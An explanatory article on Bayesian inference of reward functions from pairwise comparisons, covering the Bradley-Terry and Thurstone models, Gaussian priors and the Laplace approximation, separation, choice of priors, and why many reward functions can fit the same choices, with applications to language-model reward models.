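# Bayesian inference of reward functions from pairwise preferences, and why many reward functions fit the same choices

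## Comparisons, rewards and the Bradley-Terry model

Bayesian inference of reward functions from pairwise preferences is a statistical method for estimating what people value from their choices between pairs of options. A reward function gives each option a number, with higher numbers meaning better options. The options may be chess players, wines, paths for a robot or a language model's answers to a question. The statistician sees only the choices, assumes that options with higher reward win more often, and infers which rewards would make those choices likely. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions, since different reward functions can account for the same choices. Developers of language models use rewards inferred from comparisons to train their systems, though most keep only the single best-fitting reward function instead of the whole distribution.

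### Why people compare instead of scoring

People can be asked to compare options instead of rating them with numbers. The standard model for such comparisons is named partly after Ralph Bradley, a statistician who came to the subject through taste and smell tests. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recommended comparisons where no natural measuring scale exists, and noted that tasters judge more easily with few samples in front of them and less sensory fatigue.

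Scores also depend on who gives them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgement, the experts' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparing items removes the effect of a rater's general severity, because someone who marks everything down by a point still puts the same item first. The experts agreed with one another more when they compared pairs, though how often they declared a tie ranged from never to about a quarter of the time.

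This advantage does not always hold. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators who saw two translations side by side agreed more about the top two systems, but for other pairs of systems, the ranking of methods by agreement varied with the language pair. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports that a scale built from comparisons by five language models matched the order of human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scoring did.

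For language models, another alternative is to have people write model answers for the system to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. For qualities such as tone or politeness, there may also be no single correct answer to write. In practice, annotators often give more than one kind of feedback. In *Command A* (2025), annotators evaluating Cohere's model saw one prompt and two completions, scored each completion from 1 to 5, and then picked one of five verdicts ranging from "much better" for one side, through a tie, to "much better" for the other. The simplest models use only which completion was preferred.

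Each judgement gives very little information because it shows which option is preferred but not by how much. We can estimate the size of the gap from how often choices disagree. If people choose A over B nine times in ten and B over C six times in ten, it is natural to place A further above B than B is above C. Turning these frequencies into reward values requires an assumption about how rewards affect choices.

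### From reward to choice probability

Suppose a person perceives the reward of option A as r(A) plus a random error, perceives the reward of B in the same way, and picks the option with the higher perceived reward. Given the rewards, the error distribution determines the probability of each choice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen derivations of the model. The one used here assumes that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.

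Let the errors for A and B be independent Gumbel draws with the same spread, and let α > 0 stand for the inverse of that spread. Write a = e^(α r(A)) and b = e^(α r(B)). The probability that A's perceived value falls below some level x is

F_A(x) = exp(−a e^(−αx)),

and likewise for B with b in place of a. A wins if its perceived value lands at x and B's lands anywhere below x. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second, and adding up over all x, gives

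P(A over B) = ∫ α a e^(−αx) · exp(−a e^(−αx)) · exp(−b e^(−αx)) dx.

The two exponentials combine into exp(−(a + b) e^(−αx)). Substituting t = e^(−αx) turns the integral into ∫ a e^(−(a+b)t) dt from zero to infinity, which equals a/(a + b). Dividing top and bottom by a leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(α(r(A) − r(B))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Put another way, the log-odds of choosing A (the logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B) equal α times the reward gap.

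The factor α is called the inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics, although some papers call it the temperature. When α is near 0, the two options are almost equally likely to be chosen. When α is large, the option with the higher reward is chosen almost every time. With α set to 1, differences in reward give the following choice probabilities.

| Reward gap r(A) − r(B) | Odds of A over B | Probability that A wins |
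|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 to 1 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

The curve flattens quickly as the reward gap grows. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 2 to 3 raises the probability by only 7, so large gaps are hard to measure from choices.

The Gumbel distribution is partly a convenient choice, but it also has a rationale from psychology, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh. If a sensation is the largest of many small stimuli, its distribution approaches a Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus, whereas if it is their average, its distribution approaches a normal.

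### Linear rewards and logistic regression

So far, every option has had its own separate reward. This works when each option appears in many comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, give the example of a public chatbot arena, where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with each model appearing in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In data for training a language model, the options are individual responses, and each response is typically compared only once, with one other response. N responses then yield only N/2 comparisons, which are too few to estimate N separate rewards. Separate rewards would also be of no use for a response that nobody has compared yet.

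The remedy is to describe each option by a list of measurable features φ and to make the reward a weighted sum of them, r = θ·φ, with one reward weight in θ for each feature. Now a comparison between two responses carries information about every other response with similar features. The reward gap becomes

r(A) − r(B) = θ·φ(A) − θ·φ(B) = θ·Δφ,

where Δφ, the feature difference, is the feature vector of A minus that of B. So P(A over B) = σ(α θ·Δφ). This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with feature differences as inputs and "A won" as the outcome. It has no constant term, because swapping A and B must swap their probabilities.

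Suppose the features are the number of correct claims in an answer and its length in hundreds of words, with weights of 1 and −0.5, and let α be 1. Answer A makes three correct claims in 400 words, and answer B makes two in 100 words. The feature difference is (1, 3), the reward gap is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and A wins 38% of the time. The extra length lowers A's reward by more than the extra correct claim raises it. Someone fitting the model estimates the weights from many such wins and losses.

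In a language model the features are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe the usual method, which uses the network's internal summary of a prompt and response as φ and adds a final layer to compute the weighted sum. This summary has 4,096 numbers for the LLaMA 7B model and 12,288 for GPT-3. Developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, so φ changes along with θ, but the reward is still linear in φ.

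### What the model takes for granted

One assumption is that a single fixed reward function lies behind all the choices, so disagreement between people counts as noise around it. An example in Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, which Bradley retells, is awkward for this assumption. Two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled results show hardly any preference among the diets.

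Given the reward, the errors in different choices are independent, so the probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of its choices. The meaning of independence here depends on the source of the noise. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone wrote that his law of comparison applied ideally to a single observer who judges every pair several hundred times, with errors that vary between occasions. Sun and colleagues interpret the noise differently for language-model data. They give each annotator a fixed bias about each response, and the randomness comes from which annotator is assigned the pair. On that reading, a second judgement of the same pair by the same person adds no information, so it would be a mistake to count it as new evidence.

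The derivation requires errors to have the same spread in every comparison, so α must be the same for every pair. At α = 1 and a reward gap of 1, the model predicts that annotators choose the higher-reward option 73% of the time, whether they are comparing two short jokes or two long proofs, and whether they are careful or rushed.

The Bradley-Terry model implies *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then the probability that A beats C is at least as high as the larger of those two probabilities. The model also fixes the exact value, because reward gaps add and odds therefore multiply. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, A must beat C 95% of the time. Ten options form 45 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own probability, but the model determines all 45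 from nine reward gaps. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that no set of scores can represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

These assumptions can fail in practice, and the failures greatly affect how far the inferred reward can be trusted. But the assumptions are often close enough to true. Bradley reported that the model usually fitted well in his fairly extensive experience with food and consumer tests.

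### Thurstone's normal version

Two years before Zermelo's paper on chess, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the same picture of noisy perception in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He called whatever happens in an observer reacting to a specimen the "discriminal process", and declined to say whether it was psychical, neural or chemical. He assumed normally distributed errors, so in the simplest case the choice probability is Φ, the cumulative normal curve, applied to a suitably scaled reward gap. Bradley likened the choice between the two versions to that between logits and probits in biological assay, and fitted results are usually very similar. The versions differ more in how often they predict that a much worse option will win. If the normal curve is scaled to agree with the logistic at a gap of 1, then at a gap of 2 the better option wins about 89% of the time under the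 normal version and 88% under Bradley-Terry. At a gap of 5, the worse option wins about once in 1,000 comparisons under the normal version and about once in 150 under Bradley-Terry. A single surprising choice between very unequal options will therefore move a normal model's estimates more. The logistic form has become more common largely because it is easier to work with.

### From chess tournaments to reward models

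The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the formula in a paper usually dated 1929, to rate chess players who had not all played each other equally often. Glickman, who dates the paper to 1928, knows of no earlier publication of the model for chess (*Introductory note to 1928*). Zermelo applied it to the New York tournament of 1924, and the subject then received little attention for about 25 years. Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula independently in 1952, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing two options should not depend on what else is on offer. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which the United States adopted in the early 1960s, are also based on it. In 1973 Springall made the log-strengths linear in known variables, which is equivalent to the linear reward above.

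In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train reinforcement-learning systems, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019, building a reward model by replacing a network's output layer with one that produces a single score. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used such a reward model to train InstructGPT. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward to comparisons and then trains the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Later methods such as direct preference optimization skip the separate reward model but keep the Bradley-Terry formula in their training objective.

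### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Most of this work, from Zermelo onwards, estimates the one set of rewards that makes the observed choices most probable. This works poorly with small or lopsided data. If an option wins every comparison, for example, its best-fitting reward is infinite. The Bayesian approach, as Glickman explains, uses the results to update a prior distribution over players' strengths, which it can do even when one player has won every game or some groups of players have never played each other.

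The starting distribution, called the prior, gives the plausibility of each reward function before any comparisons. The likelihood is the probability of people's choices under a given reward function, calculated here with the Bradley-Terry formula. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each reward function and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, the plausibility of each reward function after the comparisons.

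In a simple example, there are only two candidate reward functions. Under "accuracy", a person cares mainly about getting facts right, and under "brevity", the person cares mainly about short answers. Each has a prior probability of 50%, and α is 1.

The first pair is a long, accurate answer and a short, sloppy one. The accuracy reward scores the long answer 1 point higher, so it gives a 73% probability that the person will choose it. The brevity reward scores the long answer 1 point lower, so it gives 27%. The person picks the long answer. Multiplying each reward's prior probability by the probability it gave this choice yields 0.5 × 0.73 for accuracy and 0.5 × 0.27 for brevity. After rescaling, the posterior is 73% for accuracy and 27% for brevity.

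In the second pair, the answers are equally long and one is clearly more accurate. The accuracy reward gives a gap of 2 and the brevity reward a gap of 0, so the likelihoods of choosing the more accurate answer are 88% and 50%. The person chooses it, and the posterior probability of the accuracy reward rises to 83%. The third pair resembles the first, but the person chooses the short answer, and the probability falls to 64%. One contrary choice does not rule out a candidate, because both candidates allow for error. A fourth pair on which the two rewards gave the same gap would leave the posterior unchanged, whichever answer the person chose.

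With a linear reward, every possible weight vector θ is a candidate, rather than just two, and the prior has to cover them all. The prior is usually a Gaussian centred on zero.

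## Computing the posterior from a Gaussian prior

The Gaussian prior, written N(0, σ0²I), gives each reward weight in θ an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ0². Before any choices are observed, positive and negative weights are equally plausible, and large weights are less plausible than small ones. Multiplying this prior by the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the choices gives the posterior, up to a constant. The posterior's mean and variance have no simple formula, but the posterior has a single peak that a computer can find quickly, and a Gaussian centred on that peak is often a good approximation to the whole distribution.

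### The log-posterior and its single peak

Suppose people have made n comparisons. For comparison i, let Δφ_i be the feature difference, let y_i be 1 if the first option won and 0 if it lost, and let p_i = σ(α θ·Δφ_i) be the Bradley-Terry probability that the first option wins. Taking logarithms turns the product of prior and likelihood into a sum:

L(θ) = Σ_i [ y_i α θ·Δφ_i − log(1 + e^(α θ·Δφ_i)) ] − |θ|²/(2σ0²) + constant.

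The sum over comparisons is the log-likelihood, and the term in |θ|² comes from the Gaussian. Differentiating gives the gradient,

∇L(θ) = α Σ_i (y_i − p_i) Δφ_i − θ/σ0².

Each comparison contributes its feature difference times the residual y_i − p_i, the outcome minus its predicted probability, to the gradient of the log posterior. If the predicted probability of a win is 95%, a win contributes 0.05 times the feature difference and a loss contributes −0.95 times it, so unexpected outcomes move the weights most. The prior pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. At the posterior's peak, the prior's contribution cancels the total from the comparisons.

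The derivative of p_i is α p_i(1 − p_i)Δφ_i, so differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

H(θ) = −α² Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) Δφ_i Δφ_iᵀ − I/σ0².

Here ΔφΔφᵀ is the square matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the product of the jth and kth feature differences. The curvature of L along any direction v is

vᵀHv = −α² Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)(v·Δφ_i)² − |v|²/σ0².

Every term in the sum is a square times a positive number, so the curvature is never above −|v|²/σ0². L is therefore *strictly concave*, meaning that it bends downwards everywhere. It cannot have two peaks, because it would have to dip and rise again on the line between them. It must have at least one, because the log-likelihood never exceeds zero while the prior's term falls without limit as θ grows. Both arguments depend on the prior, because the log-likelihood alone can be flat in some directions and can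 keep rising without reaching a maximum.

Maximising L is the same as maximising the log-likelihood minus (λ/2)|θ|², with λ = 1/σ0². This is logistic regression with a squared penalty (ridge or L2 regularisation). Fang and colleagues note that such a penalty guarantees a unique solution whatever the outcomes. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give the same correspondence and recommend choosing λ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on comparisons left out of the fit. This in effect chooses the prior variance from the data. The penalised fit gives only the peak of the posterior, not its spread.

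Finding the peak requires numerical work, because setting the gradient to zero leaves θ both inside and outside the exponentials. Finding the spread is harder, because turning L into probabilities requires dividing e^L by its integral over all θ, and there is no general formula for the integral of a Gaussian multiplied by many logistic functions. If the likelihood were Gaussian too, the product would be another Gaussian. Statisticians call a prior *conjugate* to a likelihood when the posterior stays in the same family as the prior. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* that the Gaussian is not conjugate to the logistic likelihood, and they sample from the posterior instead.

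### The Gaussian approximation at the peak

The *Laplace approximation* replaces L with the quadratic that has the same height and curvature at the peak θ̂. The gradient is zero there, so the quadratic has no linear term:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H(θ̂) (θ − θ̂).

The exponential of a downward quadratic is a Gaussian. This one has mean θ̂ and covariance

C = (α² Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) Δφ_i Δφ_iᵀ + I/σ0²)⁻¹,

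with each p_i evaluated at θ̂. The matrix inside the brackets is the precision, the inverse of the covariance. The prior contributes 1/σ0² of precision in every direction, and each comparison adds some along its own feature difference. How much it adds depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0475 when one side wins 95% of the time. It takes about five such lopsided comparisons to add as much precision as one even contest with the same feature difference. The outcomes affect C only by moving θ̂.

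The formula also applies when every item has its own separate reward. The feature difference for A against B then has a 1 in A's place, a −1 in B's and zeros elsewhere. With α = 1, a comparison adds p(1 − p) to the matrix's diagonal entries for A and B, and subtracts it from the two off-diagonal entries that link them. The Stanford slides show only diagonal entries, which is correct for a list of reward gaps, one per comparison, but wrong for the rewards themselves. Without the off-diagonal entries, comparing A with B would appear to give information about their average reward, but it gives information only about the gap between them.

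### One feature by hand

In this example, a single feature has Δφ = 1 in every comparison, α = 1 and the prior variance is 1. The feature could be the number of correct claims, with the first answer always containing one more than the second and matching it in every other respect. θ is then the value of one more correct claim. The first answer wins 8 of 10 comparisons.

Maximum likelihood sets 8 − 10p to zero, so p = 0.8 and θ = log 4, or about 1.39. The prior adds one more term to the equation:

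8 − 10σ(θ) − θ = 0.

Newton's method solves it by repeatedly moving θ by the gradient divided by the size of the curvature. At θ = 0, p is one half, the gradient is 8 − 5 = 3, and the curvature has size 10 × 0.25 + 1 = 3.5, so the first step moves θ to 3/3.5 = 0.857. At that point the gradient is 0.123 and the curvature has size 3.09, so the second step moves θ to 0.897. Further steps leave the first three decimals unchanged. At this peak p is 0.71, so the precision is 10 × 0.71 × 0.29 + 1 = 3.06 and the standard deviation is 1/√3.06, or 0.57.

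If the first answer instead wins 80 of 100 comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate is still 1.39 because the winning share is the same. The posterior peak rises to 1.31, the precision rises to 17.8, and the standard deviation falls to 0.24. The prior contributes 1 unit of precision in both cases, which is a third of the total after 10 comparisons and less than 6% after 100. In this example, the prior adds about as much precision as five comparisons.

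Numerical integration of the exact posterior for 8 wins in 10 gives a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.59, so the Gaussian approximation is close but slightly too low and too narrow. The exact posterior is skewed to the right because the logistic curve flattens on that side, so the log-likelihood falls more slowly. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023) derives a correction for such skew and shows numerically, on logistic-regression posteriors, that it improves estimates of the mean. In one dimension, the leading correction to the mean is the third derivative of L at the peak divided by twice the squared precision. Here it is 0.87/(2 × 9.35), or about 0.05, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the approximate and exact means.

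### When one side wins every time

Suppose instead that the first answer wins 10 comparisons out of 10. The likelihood is σ(θ)^10, which climbs towards 1 as θ grows and never turns down, so maximum likelihood runs off to infinity. The posterior peak is finite. It satisfies 10(1 − σ(θ)) = θ/σ0², or

θ(1 + e^θ) = 10σ0².

The posterior peaks at about 1.63 with prior variance 1 and at about 5.2 with prior variance 100. The observed choices are the same in both cases, but the first peak corresponds to an 84% chance of winning the next comparison and the second to 99.5%.

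| First answer's wins | Prior variance | Maximum likelihood | Posterior peak | Standard deviation (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 80 of 100 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | infinite | 1.63 | 0.65 |
| 10 of 10 | 100 | infinite | 5.2 | 4.0 |

For n wins in n comparisons, the right-hand side of the equation becomes nσ0², so the peak depends only on the product of the number of comparisons and the prior variance. A hundred wins in a hundred comparisons with variance 1 and ten wins in ten with variance 10 both give a peak at about 3.36. One-sided choices show which option people prefer and make a small gap implausible, but only the prior limits the gap's size.

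The Laplace approximation is also much worse with prior variance 100. The exact posterior has a mean of about 9.8 and a standard deviation of about 5.6. When θ is above about 5, the likelihood is nearly constant at 1, so the posterior follows the long right-hand side of the prior, which a Gaussian fitted at 5.2 doesn't capture. That Gaussian also gives a probability of almost 10% that θ is negative, which would mean that people dislike correct claims, whereas the exact posterior probability is about 1 in 50,000.

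In 1957, L. R. Ford worked out when maximum likelihood gives finite estimates for items with separate rewards. Once we fix the overall level of the rewards, the estimates are finite and unique unless the items can be divided into two groups such that no item in one group ever beat an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states this condition using a graph with an arrow from i to j whenever i has beaten j at least once. The graph must be *strongly connected*, meaning a path along the arrows leads from every item to every other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the arrows form a loop and the estimates are finite (and equal). If A beats both of the others every time, no arrow leads back to A, and its estimated reward is infinite.

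Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, extend this to each pair of items. If paths run both ways between two items, the estimated win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a path runs only one way, the estimate is exactly 1 for the item at the start of the path. If no path runs either way, every probability from 0 to 1 fits equally well. A Gaussian prior gives a proper posterior in all three cases, so readers cannot tell from a table of posterior means which values the comparisons support.

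Nobody can check Ford's condition before collecting the data, because it depends on who wins as well as on which items are compared. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a connected set of comparisons is therefore not enough. More comparisons per pair make the condition more likely to hold. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) shows that the chance that at least one compared pair has one-sided results is at most m(m − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))^L. Here m is the number of items, each compared pair is compared at least L times, and κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest strength (the exponentials of the rewards). With ten items and κ = 9, so that the best beats the worst 90% of the time, the bound drops below 1 only at 43 comparisons per pair, and at 100 it is about 0.2%. The bound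 is cautious because the graph can be strongly connected even when many pairs are one-sided.

With feature weights, the corresponding problem is *separation*, a concept Butler and Whelan take from earlier work on logistic regression. Let Δφ be the winner's features minus the loser's in each comparison. If some weight vector w makes w·Δφ positive in every comparison, scaling w up pushes the predicted probability of every observed choice towards 1, so the likelihood has no maximum. The likelihood also has no maximum if w·Δφ is zero in some comparisons and positive in the rest.

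Separation occurs easily when there are many features. If the feature differences are linearly independent, some vector w satisfies w·Δφ = 1 in every comparison, whatever the outcomes. This requires at least as many features as comparisons, but a language model's final layer has thousands of features. With 4,096 features and 4,000 comparisons, the data would usually be separable even if coin flips replaced the human choices. If a developer fits the final layer on so few comparisons, the size of the weights depends on the penalty or on when training stopped.

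Other evidence can help fix the size. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) supplements the choices with signals such as response time, since people often answer faster when they feel strongly. It uses only the order of these signals within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers, because people differ in their usual speed. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with 61% to 83% of the data.

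### Choosing the prior

Choosing a large prior variance means expecting people to be nearly unanimous before seeing any of their choices, even though it can look cautious. In the one-feature example, a prior variance of 1 puts 95% of the prior probability on win rates between 12% and 88%. A variance of 100 puts about 77% of it on win rates below 5% or above 95%.

Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, compares priors for rating sports teams on their results alone. He sets four requirements:

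- Swapping two teams should leave the prior unchanged.
- Swapping the meaning of winning and losing should leave it unchanged.
- It should be a proper distribution, with a total probability of 1.
- Dropping a team from the model should not alter the prior for the remaining teams.

A flat prior on the rewards fails the third requirement. Its posterior peaks at the maximum-likelihood estimate and is proper only when Ford's condition holds, so the prior doesn't protect against one-sided results. A Dirichlet prior, which makes the teams' strengths positive numbers that add up to 1, fails the second. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice based on the curvature of the likelihood, fails the fourth. Whelan shows this with two teams that play each other twice. The chance that they win one game each is 25% under the two-team prior, but about 22% after adding a third team that plays nobody. A family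 of conjugate priors that Davidson and Solomon proposed in 1973 also fails the fourth requirement once it meets the others.

Whelan presents two priors that meet all four. One gives each team's reward an independent Gaussian with the same variance. The other gives each reward λ a density proportional to [(1 + e^(−λ))(1 + e^λ)]^(−η), a form of the generalised logistic distribution. This second prior has the same effect on the posterior as adding η wins and η losses for each team against a fictitious opponent with reward zero. In the one-feature example, applying it to θ with η = 1 turns 10 wins and no losses into 11 wins and 1 loss, so the posterior peaks at log 11, or about 2.4. With η = ½, it peaks at log 21, or about 3.0.

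By Whelan's argument, any prior that draws the rewards independently from one proper distribution, symmetric about zero, meets the requirements, so these two are not the only choices. The requirements also do not fix the variance, which matters most when the results are one-sided. Jayasinghe and colleagues, who rank students' work from teachers' comparisons, adopt Whelan's Gaussian but treat its standard deviation as unknown and give it a half-t prior. If many items have mixed results, the comparisons help to estimate the standard deviation used for the rest. Ten wins in ten on a single feature provide very little information about the standard deviation, so the answer would depend on the half-t prior.

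Whelan's priors apply to items, while N(0, σ0²I) applies to feature weights and so implies a prior on rewards. The reward gap between two options has prior variance σ0²|Δφ|², and the rewards of A and B have prior covariance σ0² φ(A)·φ(B), so options with similar features have similar rewards. This violates Whelan's first requirement, because an option with large feature values gets a wider prior than one with small values. Such dependence on features would be unfair for sports teams, but it allows the model to generalise when the options are responses to a prompt.

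Using the same σ0 for every weight also makes the prior depend on the features' units. Suppose two answers differ by one correct claim and 300 words. If length is measured in hundreds of words, the feature difference is (1, 3), and with σ0 = 1 the reward gap has a prior standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. If length is measured in single words, the difference is (1, 300) and the standard deviation is about 300. Under the second prior, length alone almost certainly decides the choice, though nobody intended this. Rescaling the features to have comparable spreads before fitting avoids the worst cases.

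Restricting the weights further is sometimes justified. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models, uses rewards as the features, and the weights describe how much a given user cares about each one. It gives the weights a Dirichlet prior, so they are positive and sum to 1, and gives the temperature (the inverse of α) a separate prior with a median of 2. Whelan's objection to the Dirichlet has little force here, because a negative weight would mean that the user wants less of something designed to be good. A Gaussian prior would allow negative weights, but it may be reasonable to exclude them in advance.

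A *Gaussian process* puts a prior directly on the reward function instead of on the weights of a sum. Under this prior, the rewards of any finite set of options are jointly Gaussian, with a covariance that depends on how similar the options are. The linear reward with a Gaussian prior is the special case in which the covariance is σ0² φ(A)·φ(B). Other covariances allow curved relationships, such as a preference for answers of medium length. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) uses such priors to infer rewards from an expert's decisions. Qiao and Beling chose them because they thought linear rewards unrealistic for many practical problems and found that linear methods depended heavily on the modeller's choice of features. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) presents five such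 models for preferences between objects and shows which situations suit each one.

The Laplace approximation also works with a Gaussian-process prior. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), a paper on matching users with language models, uses such a prior, with covariance matrix K, for the reward of each candidate model. The approximate posterior covariance is (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where W is the precision the comparisons add. This is the earlier formula with K⁻¹ in place of I/σ0² and Thurstone's normal curve in place of the logistic. Each Newton step takes time proportional to the cube of the number of distinct options, so ten times as many options make a step about a thousand times slower.

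### One batch or several

Suppose the comparisons arrive in two batches, D₁ and D₂. Updating on the first gives a posterior proportional to P(D₁ | θ) × prior(θ). Using that posterior as the prior for the second batch gives

P(D₂ | θ) × P(D₁ | θ) × prior(θ),

which is also the result of updating on all the data at once. Since multiplication does not depend on order, the batches could come the other way round, or one comparison at a time. In the earlier example with two candidate reward functions, the three choices multiplied the odds of accuracy over brevity by 2.7, 1.8 and 0.37. The product is 1.8 in any order, which gives the same final probability of 64%.

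This relies on the model's assumption that choices are independent given θ. A researcher can still use earlier answers to pick each new pair. The probability of picking a particular pair then depends on those answers and not directly on θ, so it cancels when the posterior is normalized.

The property holds for exact updating but not for approximations. For example, the 8 wins in 10, with prior variance 1, can be split into a batch of 5 wins in 5 and a batch of 3 wins in 5. Suppose we replace the posterior after the first batch with its Laplace approximation and use that Gaussian as the prior for the second. The final peak is 0.891 and the standard deviation 0.58 if the batch of 5 wins comes first, compared with 0.879 and 0.55 if it comes second. Fitting all ten comparisons together gives 0.897 and 0.57. These discrepancies are small but can accumulate over many updates. Keeping the comparisons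 and refitting from the original prior removes them but takes more computation.

Elo ratings take the shortcut further by storing no measure of uncertainty. After each game, the system moves the two players' ratings in opposite directions by a fixed multiple of the residual. An equally surprising result therefore moves a player's rating as much in the thousandth game as in the tenth, and the final ratings generally depend on the order of the results.

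## Which rewards no number of comparisons can tell apart

Two different reward functions can give every possible observation the same probability, which statisticians call *non-identifiability*. More data cannot show which one is right, because each new choice multiplies the plausibility of both by the same number. More data does help when one option has won all ten comparisons so far, because a few losses in the next hundred would narrow down the reward gap.

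Comparisons can show at most how often people choose each option. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if some reward function reproduces the true choice probabilities, a Bradley-Terry fit with unlimited data recovers those probabilities for the kinds of pair that occur in the data. Many reward functions can produce the same choice probabilities, and the fit gives no reason to prefer one of them.

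### The test for linear rewards

Changing the weights of a linear reward from θ to θ + v changes the log-odds of a choice by α v·Δφ. If v·Δφ = 0 for every pair compared, both weight vectors fit the choices equally well. If v·Δφ is nonzero for some pair, the two vectors give different probabilities for that pair, and repeating the comparison enough times would tell them apart.

A direction v is a *null direction* if its dot product with the feature difference is zero for every pair of the kind collected. Sums and multiples of null directions are also null directions. The number of linearly independent null directions is the number of features minus the number of linearly independent feature differences among these pairs.

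Suppose the features are again correct claims and length in hundreds of words, and each additional claim takes 100 more words. Every feature difference is then a multiple of (1, 1), so v = (1, −1) is a null direction. With α = 1, the following weights all fit the same choices.

| Weights (claims, length) | Chance of choosing an answer with one more claim and 100 more words | Chance of choosing an answer with the same claims and 300 more words |
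|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 62% | 18% |
| (0.5, 0) | 62% | 50% |
| (0, 0.5) | 62% | 82% |

The weights in the top row describe someone who values accuracy and dislikes length, while those in the bottom row describe someone who likes length and does not care about accuracy. Only a pair in which accuracy and length vary separately would distinguish the two sets of weights.

Comparisons can't determine the weight on a feature that never differs within a pair. If both answers are always in English, for example, the feature difference for language is always zero, so any weight on language fits the choices equally well. Under the Gaussian prior, the posterior stays as wide as the prior along that direction, however many comparisons are collected.

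A small dataset can also miss directions that a larger one would cover. According to *The Missing Coefficients*, when L weights sum to one, n comparisons provide direct information about at most n directions, and never more than L − 1. With the paper's 29 rewards for radiology summaries, ten comparisons provide direct information about at most 10 of the 28 directions in which the weights can vary. The other directions are null directions only if further comparisons of the same kind would also miss them. Otherwise, they reflect finite-sample uncertainty, which more data will reduce.

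### Constants, prompts and separate groups

Adding the same number to every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged. If two answers have rewards of 3 and 1, the better one wins 88% of the time at α = 1, and it still does if the rewards are 103 and 101. Liu and colleagues point out that this happens in a linear model when one of the features is constant, because its weight cancels from every difference. Jayasinghe and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring their scores to sum to zero. Any such rule only chooses where to put zero, so it doesn't add or remove information about the choices.

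Comparisons of language-model responses leave much more freedom in the reward function, because both responses in a pair usually answer the same prompt. When they do, each prompt can have its own constant added to its rewards. Suppose two answers to a maths question have rewards of 2 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt have rewards of 5 and 3. Subtracting 10 from both poems' rewards gives −5 and −7. Every choice probability stays the same, but the better poem now has a lower reward than the better maths answer instead of a higher one. In a linear reward, features that depend only on the prompt, such as its topic or length, have a difference of zero in every such pair.

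The comparisons contain no direct evidence about how high a reward model's scores for one prompt should be relative to its scores for another. The model still gives every response a definite score, so scores for different prompts look comparable, but their relative levels come from the network's architecture, its training and any penalty on the weights.

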